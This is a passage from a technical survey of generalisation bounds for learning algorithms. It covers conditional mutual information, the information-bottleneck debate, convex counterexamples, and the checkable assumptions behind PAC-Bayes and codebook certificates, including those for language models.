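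Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty makes up most of the bound in their experiments and that the other terms are close to zero. They estimate the penalty with held-out data and a second-order approximation to the loss. The bound's close fit is therefore weak evidence that the information term controls generalisation.

### What the estimates cost

Estimating CMI for a training set of $n$ examples takes $2n$ labelled candidates and many training runs, because each run shows only one outcome of the coin toss for each pair. With too few runs, chance differences between them push the estimate up, even when the true value is zero, because mutual information can't be negative.

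If the loss difference for some pair takes each of its three possible values fairly often but is unrelated to the coin toss, that pair should contribute nothing to the square-root bound. Estimated from 30 runs, however, its term would average about 23 percentage points, and reducing this to 5 points would take roughly 630 runs. Hellström and Durisi suggest that such overestimation may partly explain why the bound is too large early in training.

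Each of those runs leaves $n$ labelled examples unused, so the engineer could test the network on them. With 20,000 test examples, the population risk exceeds the measured error by at most 0.9 points, with 95% confidence. The prediction-based bound in the CIFAR10 experiment was 11 points above the gap. That bound also limits only the gap averaged over training sets, whereas the test applies to the network the engineer has. For choosing a model, the test error is more accurate and takes less computation.

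The bound could still be useful if it explained why one design generalises better than another. Hellström and Durisi report that their bounds remain accurate with random labels and with changes in width, depth and learning rate. They suggest that such bounds might guide the design of networks, but leave that to future research. To show that the bounds can guide design, a designer would have to use the information estimates to find an improvement that they would not have found from test errors alone.

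Measures computed from a single trained network have a clearer practical use. They need neither repeated runs nor held-out labels, so they might help when labelled examples are too scarce to hold any back. Judging by Jiang and colleagues' figures, though, an engineer with a few hundred spare labelled images would usually do better to test the models on those.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

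The information-bottleneck theory predicts generalisation from a different quantity, the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between an input $X$ and the network's internal representation $T$. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999 that a good representation keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks first learn to fit the labels and then spend most of training compressing their inputs, and argued that this compression explains why networks generalise.

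In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) found that the compression phase appeared with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, but generally not with the more common ReLU units. Networks that showed no compression could still generalise well.

The measurements were also doubtful. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main experiment used 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns. If a network without noise gives each pattern its own representation, and the patterns are equally likely, $I(X;T)$ is 12 bits however close those representations are. Any change in the estimate then comes from rounding the activations into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that such estimates really measure how tightly the representations cluster.

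Low mutual information between a network's input $X$ and its representation $T$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier, i-RevNet, whose input can be reconstructed from its representation at any layer before the final classification step, and it performed about as well on ImageNet as comparable ordinary networks. Now suppose a network memorises 10,000 random yes-or-no labels and its representation is just its predicted label. Then $I(X;T)$ is at most 1 bit, but the gap between training and test accuracy is 50 points.

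Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) defend a weaker claim in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* If the encoder $\phi$ learns from the training data $S$, their bound on the gap is, apart from constants and smaller terms,

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\mid Y) + I(\phi;S)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the information the representation keeps about the input beyond what the label $Y$ reveals. The second is how much the encoder reveals about its training data. If the encoder was fixed before the training data were drawn, the second term is zero and a small representation does limit the gap. A one-bit representation leaves only four possible decoders for a yes-or-no label, so with 10,000 examples the Occam bound limits the gap to 1.5 percentage points. The memorising network has an equally small representation, but its encoder stores nearly 10,000 bits about the training labels, which makes the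 second term so large that the bound is useless.

Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit generalisation error, but not the only way. In many of their experiments, the generalisation gap correlated with the amount of unnecessary information in the hidden layers. Sefidgaran and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on description length, argue that the information between input and representation doesn't reflect how well an algorithm generalises. Their own measure also covers unseen examples, so by their 2025 theorem it would be at least about 0.6 bits per training example for the memorising network. Penalising $I(X;T)$ alone wouldn't reveal the memorisation, because training could keep the representation small while the encoder stored more about the training data.

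## When does an information bound fail although learning succeeds?

A trained model can reveal a great deal about its training data and still perform almost as well on new data. The simplest case is a deterministic algorithm with continuous weights, such as one that averages samples from a normal distribution. Its mutual-information bound can be infinite, however small the gap between its error on the training data and its error on new data.

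Rounding often removes this problem. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, points out that if small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, rounding them to the nearest point on a fixed grid reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the information finite. But the upper limit on the information still grows with the number of weights.

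Rounding can fail for losses that count mistakes. Livni and Moran proved that any algorithm that can learn every possible threshold, such as the softness above which a mango is bad, must sometimes reveal an unbounded amount of information. CMI avoids this problem because it is at most one bit per example. The case with many more weights than examples is harder.

### Gradient descent on convex problems

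Researchers have studied this question in stochastic convex optimisation. The weights stay within a distance $R$ of zero, and the loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of them that changes by at most $L$ times the distance they move. With suitable settings, gradient descent has an excess risk (the gap between its population risk and the lowest possible) of at most order $LR/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of weights. Livni considers these problems an ideal model of overparameterised learning, because some weights can fit the training data well and still do badly on new data. Success therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the class of models.

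*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem in which gradient descent generalises but the CMI bound stays large. Each example is a list of $2n^2$ numbers, with a 1 in a random position and 0 everywhere else. The loss is minus the inner product of the weights and the example, and $L = R = 1$. Training leaves a weight of about $1/\sqrt n$ at each position where a training example has its 1, and 0 elsewhere. The loss is therefore about $-1/\sqrt n$ on a training example and almost always 0 on a new one. With $n = 10{,}000$ training examples, the generalisation gap is about 0.01.

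These losses also show which candidate in each pair the algorithm trained on, apart from an occasional coincidence, so CMI is almost one bit per example. The bound for this setting, $LR\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, is then about 2.4, although the gap cannot exceed 2 because losses lie between −1 and 1. Each revealed bit corresponds to a loss difference of only 0.01, but the bound allows for differences as large as the full range of the loss.

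A common remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, which limits the information, and include the resulting change in loss in the bound. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a second problem in which no noise level works. Some features are zero in every training example, and gradient descent shifts their weights by a small, recognisable amount. There are so many of these weights that noise strong enough to hide the shifts changes the loss by a constant amount, while weaker noise leaves the shifts detectable. PAC-Bayes bounds that use the average posterior as the prior also fail on this problem with constant probability, though the paper leaves open whether another prior could do better. The construction is extreme, since 100 examples would require about $2\times10^{34}$ weights.

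### What every accurate learner must reveal

Livni used a simple problem to rule out the possibility that a different algorithm reveals less than gradient descent, as measured by mutual information. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, like the results of tossing $d$ coins with unknown biases. The loss is the squared distance between the weights and the example, so the best weights are the mean of the distribution. The obvious learner returns the average of the training examples.

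Suppose there are 10,000 examples and a million coins, all of them fair. The averaging learner has an expected gap of $2/n$, or 0.0002. Each coordinate of the average carries about 7.7 bits, or 7.7 million in total. The mutual-information bound on the gap is therefore 65, although the loss never exceeds 4.

A more sophisticated learner can't avoid this. An estimate that is accurate for many possible biases has to change with the observed tosses, so it contains information about them. The amount may be tiny for each coin, but it adds up over $d$ coins. If a learner comes within order $1/n$ of the lowest possible training loss, Livni's theorem implies that its mutual information is at least of order $d/n$ on some distribution, ignoring logarithms. The bound is then at least of order $\sqrt d/n$, which is larger than $1/\sqrt n$ when there are more weights than examples. Uniform convergence,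 the classical method that failed for neural networks, limits the gap here to order $1/\sqrt n$ for every learner.

Livni left open whether CMI would do better, since a model can have high mutual information just from storing one example in great detail. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) showed that it does not. The paper uses coin-toss data and a linear loss, $-L\langle w,z\rangle$. The best algorithms for such problems need order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that every algorithm that reliably reaches this accuracy has a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some distribution. At the best sample size, the CMI is then at least a constant fraction of a bit per example, so the bound stays constant while the gap is of order $\varepsilon$. A more strongly curved loss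 reduces both the CMI and the number of examples to order $1/\varepsilon$, so the bound is still constant. Measuring the information about each example separately does not help either.

The result also means that no accurate learner for these problems can depend on only a few of its training examples, as the classifier determined by ten examples did, because its CMI would be too small. Attias and colleagues also designed an adversary that receives the model and the data distribution. On some distributions, it can identify a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely mistaking a new example for one of them. This is easy with the averaging learner and fair coins, because the inner product of the weights and an example is about $1/n$ higher for a training example than for a new one, while its random variation is about $1/\sqrt{nd}$. When $d = 64n$, the difference is eight times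 the random variation.

### When loss differences reveal the training examples

The results for all accurate learners concern the weights, so they left open whether a bound based only on the difference between the two losses in each pair could succeed. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, preprint, October 2026) proves that accuracy also forces the information in these differences to be large.

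In the averaging learner, one candidate from each pair contributes a share of $1/n$ to the average. This moves the weights towards that candidate and, with half the squared distance as the loss, makes its loss about $1/n$ lower than the unused candidate's. With nearly fair coins, the other training examples add random variation of order $1/\sqrt{nd}$ to the loss difference. If $d$ is much smaller than $n$, this variation hides the $1/n$ difference. If $d$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $n$, the sign of the difference usually shows which candidate the learner trained on. The losses then reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair, and order $n$ bits in total.

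Yueksel measured this with 64 coins per example and between 50 and 3,000 training examples. The loss differences revealed about 0.9 bits per pair. Wang and Mao's loss-difference bounds, which are multiplied by the range of the loss, stayed above 2, the largest possible gap. They were at least 128 times the actual gap with 50 examples and at least 6,290 times with 3,000.

The theorem covers linear predictors with a logistic loss, a linear loss or another smooth convex loss whose slope at zero is not zero, optionally with a suitable regulariser. The weights must stay within a distance of 1 from zero, and the learner must achieve an expected excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ for every combination of coin biases, using about as few examples as this accuracy allows. For every such learner, some combination of biases keeps the range-scaled bound above a constant, even though the gap is at most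 $4L/\sqrt n$. The theorem requires accuracy for every combination because a learner that had to be accurate on only one distribution could always return the best weights for it, and these would contain no information about the training examples.

The theorem's guaranteed minimum is about 0.0004 bits per pair for a linear loss with a squared-length regulariser, far below the measured values. The theorem therefore indicates how the bound scales with $n$, but not how large it is for a particular training set. Yueksel has checked the main results with the Lean 4 proof assistant.

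The table compares the problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the third column gives the number of weights each result requires or, for Livni's result, the number beyond which the bound exceeds the gap.

| Result | Learners | Number of weights | Information bound | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues, single 1 | Gradient descent | $2n^2$ | Constant | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |
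| Haghifam and colleagues, added noise | Gradient descent | $1.5\,n^2\,2^n$ | Constant | At most order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Livni | All that fit the data to within order $1/n$ | More than $n$ | At least order $\sqrt d/n$ | At most order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Attias and colleagues, linear loss | All that are accurate with high probability | At least order $n^2\log n$ | Constant | At most order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Yueksel | All with bounded weights that are accurate on average | At least $32n$ | Constant | At most $4L/\sqrt n$ |

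Yueksel traces the failure to the bound's scaling, which uses the range of the loss differences. These differences could be as large as 2, but for the averaging learner they are typically about $1/n$. Replacing the range with their root-mean-square size gives a bound of the right order. But the root-mean-square difference is itself an upper bound on the gap, without any information term, and in the experiments with averaging it was only 12–13% above the gap. The corrected bound is accurate because it uses losses on examples the model didn't train on, so its accuracy isn't evidence that information controls the gap.

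### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Mutual information and CMI depend on the unknown data distribution, so an engineer might prefer a bound that needs only the training data and the trained model. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that if the models are flexible enough, no such bound can be close to the population risk for every algorithm and distribution.

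Suppose a network can label 1,000 equally likely inputs in every possible way, and the training data contain 500 of them. In one problem, the trained network labels all 1,000 correctly, so its population risk is zero. In a second problem, the training data and the trained network are the same, but coin tosses decided the true labels of the other 500 inputs, so the population risk is about 25%. A bound computed only from the training data and the trained network must be the same in both problems. If it is high enough for the second, it is about 25 percentage points too high for the first. An estimate that doesn't have to be an upper bound would still be wrong by about 12.5 points or more in one of them.

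Gastpar and colleagues' theorem gives the same figure, 1/8, for any class of VC dimension $d$ and at most $d/2$ training examples, apart from a term that tends to zero. The failures occur for at least 49% of the possible combinations of algorithm and distribution. The theorem applies to the Occam bound with a fixed codebook, because that bound depends only on the training error, the codeword length and the number of examples. The Occam bound can be tight for models with short codewords, but no choice of code makes it tight for every algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem also applies to bounds based on the flatness of the loss, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

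A bound that also takes the algorithm into account can be tight on every distribution if the algorithm ignores its data, because its training error is then a good estimate of its population risk. But an algorithm that learns well can't have a bound that is tight on every distribution. Parity rules, for example, give the label 1 when an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset are 1. Any two parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, and with fewer examples than input bits, more than one rule fits the data. Suppose an algorithm prefers certain parity rules and returns one that fits. Its error is zero if that rule is the true one, but 50% if the true rule is another that fits the same data. An estimate that depends only on the algorithm and the data must therefore be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of these cases.

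Held-out tests avoid this limit because they use additional examples. Gastpar and colleagues regard these tests as measurements that give little insight into why an algorithm generalises, and recommend developing bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. But a bound that depends on both can still be vacuous, as the CMI bound is in the convex examples.

### Random projection and quantisation

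In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi argue that the CMI method can be repaired. They compress the trained weights before measuring the information and add the resulting distortion to the bound, as in the lossy codebook argument. For the linear loss, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction without using the data, and keep only the component of the weights along that direction.
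2. Add noise to this single number to limit how much it reveals.
3. Multiply the direction by the noisy number to obtain a full set of weights again.

The result may differ greatly from the original weights, but with suitable scaling the differences cancel on average over the random directions. A linear loss depends only on an inner product with the weights, so the expected gap hardly changes. The single noisy number contains little information about the training data. The resulting bound is $8LR/\sqrt n$ for any algorithm, any number of weights, and any distribution on examples of length at most 1. The same method gives bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ for Livni's problem and for the strongly curved problem of Attias and colleagues.

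The new bound therefore shrinks where the earlier CMI bounds stay constant, but a much simpler argument gives a tighter bound for the linear loss. The gap is $L$ times the inner product of the weights and the difference between the training average and the true mean. The weights have length at most $R$, and the expected length of that difference is at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the expected gap is at most $LR/\sqrt n$. With $L = R = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01, the compressed CMI bound is 0.08, and the averaging learner's actual gap is at most 0.0001. Both bounds are the same for every algorithm, so neither could help an engineer choose one.

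Sefidgaran and colleagues also use compression to question whether memorisation is necessary. For the linear loss, they show that any learner can be compressed so that its average gap stays nearly the same and no adversary can reliably identify a large share of the training examples from the compressed version. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues, whose theorem requires bounded weights. With as many weights as their published theorem assumes, the expected squared length of the compressed weights grows at least as fast as $n^3$. If the loss also includes the squared length of the weights, as in the strongly curved problem, the compressed model can have almost the same gap as the original but a far higher population risk.

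For a wider family of linear predictors with non-convex losses, the new bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Sefidgaran and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to more general learning problems and whether it can guide the design of algorithms.

### Do these problems resemble trained networks?

In the convex problems, as in large networks, the models are flexible enough to overfit but some algorithms still generalise. Haghifam and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on using Gaussian noise to analyse gradient descent in deep learning. However, each result shows only that the bound fails on some distribution, which may not hold for an engineer's particular dataset. On MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy added enough noise to their networks to obtain an error bound of 16%, and test error rose by less than two percentage points. The conflict between noise and accuracy was therefore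 much milder on those data than in the convex construction.

Real data also have far more structure than independent coin tosses. For 50,000 examples, Yueksel's theorem requires at least 1.6 million independent features. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, many of them strongly correlated with their neighbours. A linear predictor trained on those pixels is well outside the theorem's conditions, and the theorem does not cover deep networks.

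Classification can also avoid the problem of many bits that each barely affect the loss. For a classifier with no training errors, the information in each pair's 0–1 loss difference equals the population error rate, which is also the generalisation gap, so this information is small whenever the gap is small. CMI bounds also match the best possible rates for learning classes of finite VC dimension when some rule in the class makes no errors.

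The same problem could arise with the cross-entropy loss that most networks minimise. Suppose a network classifies every example correctly, with a loss of 0.001 on each training example and 0.01 on each new one. The losses reveal which examples were used for training, so a square-root bound for losses capped at 1 would be 1.18, although the gap between training and new losses is 0.009. A bound based on whether the predictions are correct would be zero. An engineer who used the first bound to guide training might add noise to hide a difference that causes no classification errors.

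## Which assumptions can a practitioner check?

A certificate is valid only if the assumptions of its theorem hold, so a small bound can still be false. An engineer can make some assumptions true by construction, for example by choosing a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Others involve a quantity that the engineer can estimate from fresh data, such as how often a compressed model disagrees with the original. But the engineer can't use examples from the training distribution to check whether deployment data will follow the same distribution, or to rule out a rare failure that no sample contains.

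### Independent examples

The Occam bound assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples consists of ten copies each of 1,000 documents. For a model with a 100-bit codeword, using all 10,000 examples in the formula limits the gap to 6.0 points. Only 1,000 of them are independent, so the correct limit is 19.0 points.

A program can find exact copies easily and near copies with more effort, but repeated text doesn't always violate the assumption that examples are drawn independently. Two independent draws can produce the same message if that message is common, and deleting one of them changes the distribution that the guarantee covers. Random sampling from a fixed archive makes the draws independent, but the guarantee then covers the archive and not future data. Without such sampling, an engineer can look for signs of dependence, such as errors that cluster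 by author or by week, though finding none doesn't prove independence.

Tokens within a text clearly depend on one another. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use martingales to count them separately all the same. Fix a model and, for each token, take the loss it incurs minus its expected loss given all the preceding text. This difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so the running total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Azuma's inequality limits that total much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms. Dividing $\delta$ among the models in a codebook then gives, for $m$ tokens,

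$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(w)\mid x_{<i}\big] \le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_i(w) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(w)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on the $i$th token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $\hat\Delta$ is the root-mean-square range of the losses.

The left-hand side of the bound covers only contexts from the training data, as in the later bounds of Finzi and Qiu. To test whether a bound on these contexts is still informative, Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to redraw the next tokens in training contexts. For GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on the redrawn tokens was 97.9% correlated with average accuracy on other tasks. This is modest evidence, because larger models in the same family tend to do better on almost any measure.

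The martingale guarantee still holds when documents are copied, but it is weaker. In a second copy, the earlier text determines the next token, so the expected loss equals the observed loss, but the formula still counts the copied tokens in $m$. If every document appears ten times, the limit on the average gap between the two losses shrinks by a factor of 3.2. Nine-tenths of the tokens in that average have no gap, so the gap on the first copies could be ten times the stated limit.

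Another approach groups the examples so that no two in a group depend on each other. This helps little with text, because a token may depend on every earlier token in its document. Each group can then hold only one token per document, so the effective sample size is again roughly the number of documents.

When a model collects its own data, a bound on its error may not describe how it performs on cases it rarely collected. Suppose a shopper buys only the mangoes that the current rule recommends and updates the rule after each purchase. A martingale bound still applies, but only to the average error on the mix of mangoes the shopper bought. If 1% of them were green, a new rule could misjudge every green mango and add only one percentage point to that average. It would then do far worse at choosing among green mangoes than the bound suggests.

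The shopper can correct for this by randomising purchases, recording each mango's probability of being bought, and dividing its loss by that probability. If some mangoes had only a 1% chance of purchase, the weighted loss can reach 100, and the bound on the gap can be up to 100 times larger.

### Priors and base models

When a codeword describes only the changes made by fine-tuning, the base model, like the prior or codebook, must not depend on the certification examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify fine-tuned models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They point out that the base model may already contain a lot of information about the task, provided it was fixed independently of the certification examples.

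Contamination can produce an error bound that is low but false. Suppose a base model has memorised the 1,000 yes-or-no labels used to compute the bound, and fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged. The model makes no errors on those examples, and one bit is enough to encode the lack of change. The formula then gives an error bound below 0.4%, although the model might be wrong on half of all new examples.

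Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the base models' training data, which is weaker evidence than a search of that data would be. They also describe the benchmarks as standard evaluation sets for these models, so a developer might have chosen a base model partly for its score on some of the same examples, even without training on them. Accounting for that choice would probably raise the limit on the generalisation gap only slightly. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, which adds about one percentage point to the limit for an 80-bit codeword and 792 examples, the size of their smallest dataset. But an outsider doesn't know how many candidates there were.

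If the developer has published the base model's training corpus, an engineer can search it for the examples. If the model can complete an example word for word, that example was probably in the corpus, but a failure to complete it is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The safest option is to collect new examples after the base model's release.

Partial contamination is manageable if an audit can put an upper limit on the number of leaked examples. Suppose a model makes 400 errors on 10,000 examples, and at most 500 of those examples leaked into the base model's training data. Its error rate on the other 9,500 is at most about 4.2%, and the engineer can apply the bound with that rate and 9,500 examples. This works only if the leaked examples were a random selection. If they were mostly easy, the remaining examples no longer represent the original distribution.

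### Paying for choices

Any choice made after looking at the data adds bits to the code length, just as choosing among several codes does. Lamb and colleagues add $\lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ bits for selecting one of $K$ configurations, and one bit for recording whether they compressed the file. A prompt written in advance adds no bits, but a prompt selected using the certification examples needs its own codeword.

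Most such choices add few bits, but an engineer can easily forget to count them. Someone might remove odd examples, change the definition of an error or train again after a disappointing result, without listing the alternatives. Choosing among bounds counts too, because the smallest of five separate 95% certificates is guaranteed to hold with probability only 75%. Optimising a parameter needs no correction only if the theorem holds for all its values at once, as it does for $\lambda$ in the bound that Lamb and colleagues use.

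### Priors that use some of the data

A split-sample prior is one of two kinds of prior that can depend on the training data without making the bound invalid. The engineer chooses the prior using one part of the data and computes the bound on the rest, while the posterior may still use all the data. In the earlier example with a million weights and 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats limited the gap to 22 points. If centring the prior on the result of training on 25,000 of the examples reduces the divergence to 200 nats, the limit falls to 6.5 points, even though only the other 25,000 examples are used to compute the bound and the empirical risk.

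Giving up half the examples is worthwhile if it reduces the complexity term by more than half. Having copies of the same example in both halves would undermine the guarantee. If the engineer doesn't train on the second half at all, the divergence is zero and the method becomes a held-out test.

A differentially private prior can use all the data. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that an engineer can choose a prior with such an algorithm by adding roughly

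$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}$$

nats to the complexity term. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, this is 65 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, enough on its own for a limit of 5.7 points. For $\varepsilon = 1$ it is about 5,150 nats, and the limit exceeds 50 points.

The bound's per-example term doesn't vanish as the dataset grows unless the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Earlier bounds for learning algorithms that are themselves private had a similar restriction, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove for discrete data. Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm and has to be proved, because experiments can only show that a claim of privacy is false.

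Frey and colleagues note that their theorem also permits a prior computed from the same examples. But the engineer must then prove that the loss meets the theorem's condition for models that depend on those examples, and a bounded loss is no longer enough to give a useful version of that condition. Symmetric priors are another way to use the data, though practical training methods only approximate them.

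### Bounded losses

Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a known range. Suppose a model's loss is zero except on one input in 100,000, where it is a million. Its population risk is 10, but a sample of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of missing the failure and giving an empirical risk of zero.

Some theorems replace the assumption that the loss has a bounded range with a weaker one. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with light tails, meaning that very large values are extremely rare, and for losses with a bounded moment or variance. Samples can't confirm these assumptions either, since a rare failure that is missing from the sample would also be missing from the variance estimate. An engineer needs some other reason to believe them, such as a physical limit on the quantity being predicted.

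Capping a loss makes it bounded by construction, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. For language models, Lotfi and colleagues' earlier paper, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), instead smooths the predictions by mixing in a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

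No token then has a probability below $\alpha/V$, and the loss in bits has a range of $\log_2\big(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$. More smoothing narrows this range but can raise the loss on each token by up to $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ bits. The table gives both effects for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The last two columns multiply the range by the square-root term of the bound, then add the largest possible rise in loss.

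| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Range (bits) | Largest rise in loss (bits) | Total, square-root term 0.1 | Total, square-root term 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.001 | 2.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.014 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.152 | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.000 | 2.56 | 1.16 |

A model with a shorter codeword or more training tokens has a smaller square-root term and needs less smoothing. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original model, whose loss is infinite if it gives the correct token zero probability. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.01$ reduces that loss to about 22 bits.

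### The certified model and the deployed model

Smoothing is one of several ways the model in the theorem can differ from the one people use. If a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of randomly drawn networks to 16.1%, as in one of Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, up to half of the networks could still have errors above 32%. A majority vote over the posterior has at most twice the average error, because it is wrong only on inputs where at least half of the posterior is wrong. Neither bound applies to the single network at the posterior's centre, which is often the one an engineer wants to deploy.

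Lamb and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying a single quantised model. Their guarantee applies in deployment only if the prompt and numerical settings stay the same. Extending it to the unquantised original requires a limit on how often the two models disagree.

To extend the quantised model's error bound to the original model, a practitioner can measure how often the two disagree on fresh inputs from the same distribution. These inputs don't need labels. The training examples can't be used for this, because the original model depends on them and has no short codeword, so it could agree with the quantised model on those examples and disagree elsewhere. If the two models disagree on 1% of 10,000 fresh inputs, their overall disagreement is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence. Adding this to the quantised model's error bound gives a bound on the original's error. If the quantised model's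 bound also has 95% confidence, the combined bound has 90%.

### Why mutual information is hard to certify

Because $I(S;W)$ depends on the unknown data distribution, an engineer might try to estimate it by repeating the training. Each observation is a training set and the model it produced, so $N$ observations require $N$ training runs on independent datasets.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on what such estimates can guarantee. Suppose a method reports a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with probability at least 99% for every distribution. Then, for any distribution and any $N \geq 50$ observations, the reported value is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with probability at least 96%. This limit is 27 bits for 1,000 training runs and 47 bits for a million, whereas the true mutual information for the averaging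 learner in the coin-toss problem was 7.7 million bits.

Their proof for KL divergence shows why. Suppose someone knows a distribution $P$ and has $N$ samples from an unknown distribution $Q$. Now suppose the samples come instead from a mixture that draws from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. By the mixture inequality, the divergence from $P$ to this mixture is at most $\ln N$. But there is at least a one in four chance that none of the $N$ draws from the mixture come from $P$, in which case they look exactly like draws from $Q$. A method that is reliable for the mixture must therefore usually return at most $\ln N$ for $Q$ too, however large the true divergence is.

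This theorem concerns lower bounds, but a generalisation certificate needs an upper bound, which a similar argument shows is even harder to obtain. A training program might store its entire training set in the last digits of the weights once in $N$ runs on average. This may not happen in any of $N$ test runs, but it can add any amount of mutual information. A method that was 99% reliable for every program would therefore have to report an infinite upper bound nearly every time. The problem is smaller for CMI, which can't exceed $n$ bits, so an event with probability $1/N$ adds only about $n/N$ bits.

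An estimate of mutual information can still be accurate without being a guaranteed bound. McAllester and Stratos write mutual information as a difference between two entropies and estimate each by fitting a probability model. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, their estimate was 104.2, while a popular contrastive method stopped at 4.85 nats, the logarithm of its batch size of 128. They tuned every method to match the known value as closely as possible, which an engineer couldn't do with real data. Each entropy estimate can serve as an upper bound, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

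PAC-Bayes and codebook bounds avoid the problem because they don't use the average posterior over all possible training sets, so one training run is enough. For a PAC-Bayes bound, the engineer chooses the prior and posterior, perhaps two normal distributions, and calculates the KL divergence between them with a formula. For a codebook bound, the engineer counts the bits in a file. The problem returns if the posterior is the unknown distribution of networks that gradient descent would produce from different random seeds, because the engineer would have to estimate it.

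An engineer can still prove an upper limit on mutual information from the algorithm's design, for example when the algorithm receives only a few hundred yes-or-no answers from the data. The table lists the main assumptions and how an engineer might check them.

| Assumption | Bounds that need it | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a known range | Basic Occam, PAC-Bayes, mutual-information and CMI bounds | By construction: count errors, cap the loss or smooth the predictions |
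| The loss has light tails or limited variance | Versions for unbounded losses | No test on samples is enough; it needs separate knowledge of the loss |
| The prior and base model don't depend on the certification examples | Occam and standard PAC-Bayes bounds | By construction: fix them first and collect new examples; otherwise, search the base model's training data |
| The bound includes the cost of every data-dependent choice | Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds; held-out tests that compare several models | By construction: list the options in advance and record the choice |
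| The algorithm that selects the prior is differentially private | PAC-Bayes bounds with private priors | A proof about the algorithm; experiments can only refute it |
| The certified model is the deployed model | All | By construction: deploy the certified version; otherwise, estimate disagreement on fresh unlabelled inputs |
| The examples are independent | All except martingale and other dependent-data bounds | By construction when sampling randomly from an archive; otherwise, look for copies and clustered errors, which can't prove independence |
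| New contexts resemble the training contexts | Martingale bounds, when applied to new documents | Estimate: measure the loss on new documents |
| The mutual information is below a stated value | Mutual-information bounds | A proof from the algorithm's design; training runs alone can't give a distribution-free certificate |
| Deployment data follow the training distribution | All, when applied to deployment | Training data can't test this; it needs data from deployment |

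## Does a mixture-prior bound yield a better training method?

A bound's complexity term can suggest what to penalise during training, even if nobody can certify the bound's value. In 2025, Sefidgaran and colleagues turned their bound on representations into a training method. It adds an estimate of the representations' description length to the training loss, with a Gaussian mixture for each class as the prior.

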